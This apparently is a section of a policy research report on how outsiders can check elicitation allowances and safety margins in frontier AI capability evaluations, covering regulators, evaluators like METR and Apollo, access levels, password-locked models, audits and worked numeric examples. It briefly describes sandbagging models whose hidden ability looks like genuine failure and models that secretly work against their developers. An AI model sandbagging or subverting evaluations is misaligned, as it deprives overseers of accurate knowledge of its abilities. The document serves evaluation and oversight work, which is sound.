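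The publication terms are mixed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions limit its conclusions. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so. Transluce will not be able to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

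### How each mandate affects the claim

These bodies would probably use the same result differently. Suppose again that a model solves 42 of 100 intrusion tasks and the threshold is 60. Under the European code, the developer has to choose a margin and defend the conclusion that the risk is acceptable. The UK institute would be more likely to report the score, explain how it tested the model and compare the result with earlier models. CAISI might place the model on a common scale with a confidence interval. METR might ask whether the developer's whole argument still holds if the true score is 55.

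A regulator can check whether a team had 20 days and qualified staff more easily than it can decide whether a 10-point margin was right. That makes rules about resources attractive, but a developer can meet them and still choose poor scaffolds. An institute that only informs ministers can be frank about uncertainty because it doesn't have to pass or fail the model, but others may treat its report as a pass. An invited evaluator can learn more from the inside than a regulator or such an institute can, but NPR describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess. An evaluator that expects to need access again next year has a reason to accept narrow terms.

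The table compares the bodies on the five points. The entries for Apollo and SecureBio describe their current projects with OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Body | Reference adversary | Access | Time | Claim made | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission (rules for developers) | The misuse actors relevant to each risk | Adequate for the test, including a helpful-only model if one exists | At least 20 business days, as an example | The developer must show that the risk is acceptable | Required, but with no set size |
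| AI Security Institute | Varies from novices to well-resourced actors | Agreed with developers before release | From a few days to several weeks | A snapshot of abilities, not a certificate of safety | No general figure, though it sometimes notes a likely underestimate |
| CAISI (Chinese open-weight models) | None in its rankings, which compare models with one another | Downloadable weights | Varies, with preliminary results for Kimi K3 | How capable a model is compared with others | Confidence intervals, which don't cover missed elicitation |
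| METR | Mainly the model itself, acting without human direction | From limited early pilots to employee-like access at Anthropic | Often three or four weeks, with a longer arrangement at Anthropic | Sometimes that a specific risk is low, or that a developer's argument holds | Argued case by case |
| Apollo Research | A model that secretly works against its developer | Selected models, training records and staff | Four months for a team of six | Whether the evidence supports four claims about subversion | No capability margin, but it will report what it couldn't assess |
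| SecureBio | People seeking chemical or biological weapons | Limited, for a review of one chapter | Review under way in October 2026 | Whether Anthropic's reasoning about these weapons is sound | Depends on the margin in Anthropic's own argument |

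## How an outsider can check an allowance

The bodies in that table can defend their allowances with tests and documents that most readers will never see. An outsider can check whether an allowance is large enough in five ways. The easiest is to read the developer's published test conditions. With more access, an outsider can review transcripts of failed runs, have a second team try to beat the score, or plant a hidden ability in a model and see whether the evaluators find it. The most direct check is to compare the evaluators' forecast with what the model later does, but the result may come too late to affect the release.

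### Reading the stated conditions

Anyone can compare a developer's claim with the test conditions described in its public report. If the developer claims to have matched an attacker who has the weights, but the report describes only prompting, the claim fails because that attacker could also fine-tune the model. This check can't detect mediocre work that is described accurately, since an agent with "a terminal and a browser" could have a good scaffold or a poor one.

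How well an outsider can check an allowance depends largely on how detailed the report is. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that they had helped to write. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were among the most detailed of their time. At least one report fully met 8 of the 23 criteria on at least one test. For another 8, the best report met the standard partially.

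No report met the other seven. None gave full details of how the testers elicited the model, and none stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusions. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but Reed and colleagues also wanted to know how the results would combine. Readers who don't know what score would have counted as dangerous can't work out how large a safety margin the developer thought it had.

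Leaving out a comparison can also hide how little safety margin is left. Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. One comparison is rough because the experts took a harder version of the test. Many evaluators treat a score below expert level as a reason to rule out a danger, but Google DeepMind could not have relied on that argument for these tests.

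Three reports from one season are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. They also recognise that elicitation details may help attackers or competitors. In that case, they suggest the developer could give the full details to an independent reviewer, who would state publicly whether the work followed best practice.

In the Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described some of their elicitation. The entry for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is "Not Mentioned". Those five may have done elicitation without reporting it, but an outsider has nothing to check.

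Even the better descriptions vary in usefulness. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 mentions custom training, scaffolds and prompting but doesn't specify which tests used which. Google DeepMind gave time budgets for some of its tests of AI research ability, such as 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Each totals about 32 hours, so another team could give a later model the same amount of time.

### Reading the failed runs

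A reviewer with transcripts can check the evaluators' judgement one run at a time. METR's 2024 guidelines contain criteria for this review. Every run that the evaluators count as a failure should have a summary of what happened and why. The failure should be real or a trade-off, not spurious. The reviewer also looks for at least one acceptable reason for leaving it uncorrected:

- The failure didn't appear on the development set.
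- It was a real failure that the evaluators tried and failed to fix there.
- It was a trade-off, and a fix that worked on the development set didn't carry over to the test set.
- It remained after the evaluators had dealt with the five biggest causes of failure.

Under METR's wording, a failure would pass if it met either condition, so a team could satisfy the reviewer by labelling every failure real. The criteria make more sense if a failure has to meet both. METR describes a review of test-set transcripts, but most of the acceptable reasons concern the development set, so a reviewer who sees only the test runs has to trust the evaluators' account of what they tried earlier.

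The check can refute the claim that the remaining failures reflect the model's limits. In the invented example, the model failed 58 of 100 intrusion tasks. Suppose a reviewer finds that in six of those failures, the agent submitted an answer without checking it, with plenty of budget left. METR classes such failures as spurious, so the evaluators could have counted those runs as successes and would have to explain why they reported 42 successes instead of 48.

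Some warning signs are visible in the scores alone. In METR's example, an agent scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 in repeated attempts at a task with a 10-point scale. Such uneven results may mean that the software sometimes crashes or that the instructions can reasonably be read in two ways. An outsider could look for this pattern without seeing any dangerous material.

However, there is no transcript of an approach that nobody tried, and a model that sandbags may leave a record that looks like a genuine failure.

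### Having a second team try to beat the score

METR's first closing declaration is that the evaluators know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. METR explains this as a belief that another team is unlikely to do significantly better on the test set.

The declaration only requires evaluators to state that no known approach would predictably produce a large gain within a week. METR accepts that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might do so. If a second team gets a large gain from a publicly available scaffold, the declaration was wrong. But if it finds the gain only after trying dozens of other strategies, the declaration may have been correct even though the allowance was too small. An outsider should therefore judge the declaration and the allowance separately.

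METR also doesn't define a dramatic improvement, so if a second team gained 13 points, the original evaluators could say they had meant 30. Evaluators could prevent this by putting a number and a time limit in the declaration, for example that no team using published methods will gain more than 10 points in three weeks.

The second team needs access to the same model and tasks, and a comparable computing budget, because otherwise a higher score may reflect an easier test. It also needs time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build tailored scaffolds or repeat failed tests. If a team fails to beat the score in a week, that is therefore little evidence for the allowance, although beating it in that time would refute the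 allowance.

The RE-Bench disagreement resembles the test METR proposed, though nobody set out to check a declaration. Another such case involves SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems in laboratory protocols. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended format, which requires the model to identify every correct choice. Reed and colleagues report that o3 scored 44% and o1 35%.

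SecureBio's format was much harder, and OpenAI had used an early version with slightly different questions, so the lower scores don't mean that SecureBio's elicitation was worse. But the retest showed an improvement from o1 to o3 that had not appeared in the easier format. An evaluator who used that gain to set an allowance for the next model would have allowed 0 points based on the easier format and 9 based on the retest.

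### Planting a hidden ability

A second team can show that the first missed something, but neither knows how much the model can do. Evaluators can know this if someone deliberately hides a known ability in the model. METR suggests running the whole evaluation on a password-locked model, which is trained to show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. If the procedure works, the lock shouldn't change the final score.

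To check an allowance, an outsider needs a model that someone can train, though it need not be the developer's newest. An auditor could train an open-weight model to perform worse without a password, mix it with ordinary models and ask the evaluators to measure them all. Suppose the locked model solves 15 tasks without the password and 42 with it, and the evaluators raise its score to 38 without having the password. They have recovered 23 of the 27 hidden points, or about 85%, and missed 4. If they had claimed that their method missed at most 2 points, this result would refute the claim for this model.

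This check tests the team and its method, so the result can't establish what hidden abilities the new model has. The earlier experiments showed that fine-tuning can recover some planted abilities easily but miss others. A team that knows it is being tested may also work harder than usual. METR didn't make the check a firm requirement.

METR recommends a simpler check for every evaluation, which is to run the procedure on a reference model such as GPT-4 and see whether the score is reasonable. An outsider could choose an older public model that several good teams have already tested. If the evaluators' score for that model is far below the other teams' scores, their result for the new model is probably too low as well.

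### Comparing the forecast with what happened

METR proposes to check its second declaration, that the safety margin is large enough, by measuring the model's performance later and comparing it with the projection. STREAM also has a criterion for predictions of near-term performance.

To check an allowance, an outsider needs a dated forecast, the original test and continued access to the same model. With all three, an outsider can show that the margin was too small. For example, a forecast of at most 52 points within six months was wrong if someone scores 55 in the fourth month. If the developer withdraws the model after four months, outsiders cannot check a six-month allowance.

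A forecast can also appear to hold because nobody tried hard to test it, or because the people who exceeded it didn't report their results. An attacker who finds a better scaffold has no reason to publish it. The comparison is therefore most useful when a capable team retests the model on a fixed date.

If evaluators state 90% confidence that a score will stay within the allowance, it should exceed the allowance about once in ten times, so one miss proves little. Three misses in ten such forecasts could still be bad luck, since three or more would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the forecasts are independent. Four or more would occur only about 1% of the time, and would give an outsider good reason to demand larger allowances from the same team.

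The European Commission's code requires developers to make some forecasts of this kind. They must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and they may give a range or a probability distribution. These estimates are mostly about future models, not better elicitation of a current one, but they would show whether a developer tends to underestimate progress.

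### How much access outsiders get

Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access based on what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them, and how long they have. The last column of the table shows how these levels apply to the checks described here.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's tests | Time | Checks it makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
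| AL1 | Prompts, written reasoning, a helpful-only version, and safety filters switched off | Assertions about the results and elicitation techniques | At least 20 business days | A second team using prompts and scaffolds |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning, control over how the model picks words, and the probabilities it gives them | A detailed description of the methods | At least 20 business days | A second team that can fine-tune, or a planted ability |
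| AL3 | Also the model's internal activity and full control of the training objective | Full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | A review of the developer's failed runs |

A reviewer of failed runs doesn't need to use the model, but Charnock and colleagues include full transcripts only in their highest access level. They allow developers to mix levels, so a developer could share transcripts without exposing the model's internals. The developer might still have to redact dangerous biological details or descriptions of weak safeguards.

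Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly within reach for leading developers. In practice, time has been a tighter limit. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a quarter of the 20 business days in the European code's example. Charnock and colleagues relied on public information, so some evaluators may have had more access than was publicly reported.

The code also makes some outside testing possible after release. According to the European Commission, developers must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and any written reasoning from both. A developer can't normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days, and it can't train on their tests without permission. The exemption for similar or safer models applies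 here too. Evaluators could use this access to try to beat the original score, but the rules don't guarantee that any will.

### What regulators and auditors will see

The European AI Office should see far more than the public. Before releasing a model, developers send the office a Model Report that justifies the release and includes "details of the safety margins incorporated". They must also describe how they elicited the model's capabilities and the conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. Reed and colleagues found neither full elicitation details nor such conditions in the three public reports. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires. The public may get only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

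The report must also contain at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five are enough to understand the task, but not to audit the scoring. If a fault affects 10% of runs, the chance that five random samples include none of those runs is

0.9^5 ≈ 59%.

The AI Office would need 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. It can ask for more, and developers must then provide a sufficiently large number.

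Public safety policies are a weaker basis for an audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded 12 of them against 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. It gave one policy half marks for not connecting elicitation to a threat actor. More broadly, developers often use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which make it hard to determine later whether they kept their commitments. The grades cover only written promises, so a developer with a vague policy might still run good tests. A policy that combined the best current practice on every criterion would score 54%, so developers could promise considerably more by adopting what is already in other policies.

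Vague promises matter more when laws refer to them. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own safety policy, but it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which became law in July 2026, goes further. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as the first such law to require an annual independent audit. The requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. According to another law firm's summary, Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), audits begin on 1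 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

The audits will cover compliance with the Act and the developer's internal controls for compliance. An auditor could find that a developer published its policy, assessed the risk and followed its own procedures, and never ask whether a 10-point allowance was large enough. The audit would be more useful if the policy promised something specific, such as 300 hours of elicitation by named specialists, because the auditor could check time records and staff qualifications.

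Auditors may also be hard to find. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the law describes a profession that doesn't yet exist. Developers and would-be auditors have until 2028 to build it. An accountant could verify that testers worked 300 hours, but judging whether they used those hours well would take someone with experience like METR's.

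### One claim audited both ways

Suppose a developer reports that its model solves 42 of the 100 intrusion tasks and that the threshold is 60. The developer cites 300 hours of expert work to support its claim that better elicitation will add no more than 10 points in the next six months, which would leave the model at 52 or below.

An outsider can't recompute the 10-point allowance, so a second team tests it by spending three weeks with the model. Using a different scaffold that it builds, the team gets a score of 55. This is more than 10 points above the original score, so the allowance was too small, though the model is still 5 points below the threshold.

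The developer now needs a new argument. Adding the original 10 points to 55 would give 65, but the second team has already found part of the gain those points were meant to cover. To stay below 60, the developer must show that less than 5 points remain. That will be hard because it has already underestimated the remaining gain once. Under the European code, it would probably have to update its Model Report, because the new result undermines the original justification.

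Before accepting the refutation, the outsider should check that the 55 wasn't luck. If the second team's true average were 52, and runs were independent with equal chances of success, a single run on each task would still score 55 or more about 31% of the time. With eight runs on each task, an average of 55 would be convincing evidence that the true average is above 52.

Now suppose the developer makes a numeric claim instead. It plans to train the model further, with up to four times the effective compute, and says that the score rises by 6 points with each doubling. Four times is two doublings, so the predicted score is

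42 + 2 × 6 = 54.

The developer publishes the data behind the slope. Four models, each with twice the effective compute of the one before, solved 24, 28, 34 and 42 tasks. An outsider can fit a line and confirm the average of 6 points per doubling. But the gains were 4, 6 and 8 points, so the gain per doubling may be growing. If that pattern continues, the next doubling will add 10 points.

| Points per doubling | Predicted score at four times the compute | Below 60? |
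|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | Yes |
| 6 | 54 | Yes |
| 9 | 60 | No |
| 10 | 62 | No |

The pattern may also be noise. With 100 tasks per model, sampling error alone makes these scores compatible with any slope from about 2 to 10. The outsider has therefore found that the evidence doesn't establish a pass, though the predicted 54 could still be right. To establish a pass, the developer would need to rule out a slope of 9 or more, which it could try to do by testing more models or using more tasks.

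The numeric audit took perhaps an afternoon and required no access to the model. But it could not have revealed the 13 points that the second team found, because the calculation starts from the measured score of 42. Starting from 55, four times the compute would raise the score to 63 even at the lowest slope in the table. The better scaffold might also help the smaller models and change the slope, so the developer should test all four again before recalculating.

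The two margins also cover different errors, with 10 points for better elicitation of the current model and 12 for further training. If the developer had covered both at the start, the total would have been 64, and the outsider could have rejected the claim without any testing.

### What can be recomputed

The table compares the two schemes from the outsider's point of view.

| | Elicitation allowance | Numeric margin |
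|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Hours, attempts, scaffolds, and judgements about failed runs | Scores and effective compute for several models, a fitted slope and the planned scale-up |
| Who holds them | The testing team, with a summary for outsiders | The developer, which may treat compute figures as trade secrets |
| What an outsider can recompute | The score, with access to the model and tasks, but usually not the allowance | The whole margin, if the developer publishes the inputs |
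| What stays a judgement | How much ability the testers missed | Whether the trend will continue and the score tracks danger |
| How a developer could game it | Use weak testers, stop early or label fixable failures as real | Leave out inconvenient models, or choose a flattering test or definition of effective compute |
| Cost of checking | Weeks of skilled work by a second team | Hours for the arithmetic, but far more to measure the inputs again |

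A numeric margin loses its advantage if the developer keeps the inputs secret, as with Anthropic's sixfold buffer. An elicitation allowance becomes easier to check if the evaluators record what each part of their effort achieved.

### Fixing the effort and measuring the gain

In a hybrid scheme, evaluators could commit to an amount of effort before testing, then record how much the score rises with each part of it. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a similar approach for AI evaluations in general. Evaluators would register their goals, design and plan before they begin, and later document and justify any changes. Readers could then see when and why the plan changed, which makes selective reporting harder, as registration does in medical trials.

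Suppose the plan is 300 hours of work in three equal blocks, with a measurement on held-out tasks after each. The score starts at 28 and rises to 36, 40 and then 42. The gains are 8, 4 and 2 points, so each is half the one before. If every later gain is a fixed fraction r of the previous one, and the latest gain is g, the total still to come is

g × r / (1 − r).

With g = 2, that is 2 points if r is 0.5 and 6 points if r is 0.75. The total reaches the threshold of 60 only if r is at least 0.9. An outsider can repeat this calculation, try other values of r and ask why the evaluators chose theirs.

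The formula would still have failed in the hypothetical audit, where the second team found 13 more points. A curve from one team measures only the returns on that team's ideas, so the plan could reserve 100 of the 300 hours for a separate team that hasn't seen the first team's work.

Comparing the two teams' results task by task gives another estimate. Suppose the first team solved 42 tasks, the second solved 55, and both solved 40 of the same ones. The first team then found 40 of the second team's 55, or about 73%. If it found the same share of all the tasks the model can solve, the total is 42 divided by 0.73, or about 58. Biologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The method works only if the teams search independently. Teams that use similar scaffolds will miss many of the same tasks, which makes the estimate too low. The evaluators would therefore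 have little basis for reporting a pass when the estimate is 58 and the threshold is 60.

Evaluators could also game this scheme by doing their best work before the official hours begin, or by saving weak ideas for the last block so that the curve appears to flatten. A dated record of code changes would help an auditor detect the first trick. The second is harder to detect, because a team that is holding back good ideas may leave similar records to a team that has run out of them.

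The hybrid also costs more than a single team's test, since the evaluators have to measure the score repeatedly and pay for separate work. A developer could use it only for models whose scores are close to a threshold, but would have to define "close" before testing. Otherwise, it could decide that an inconvenient score was not close enough to require the hybrid.
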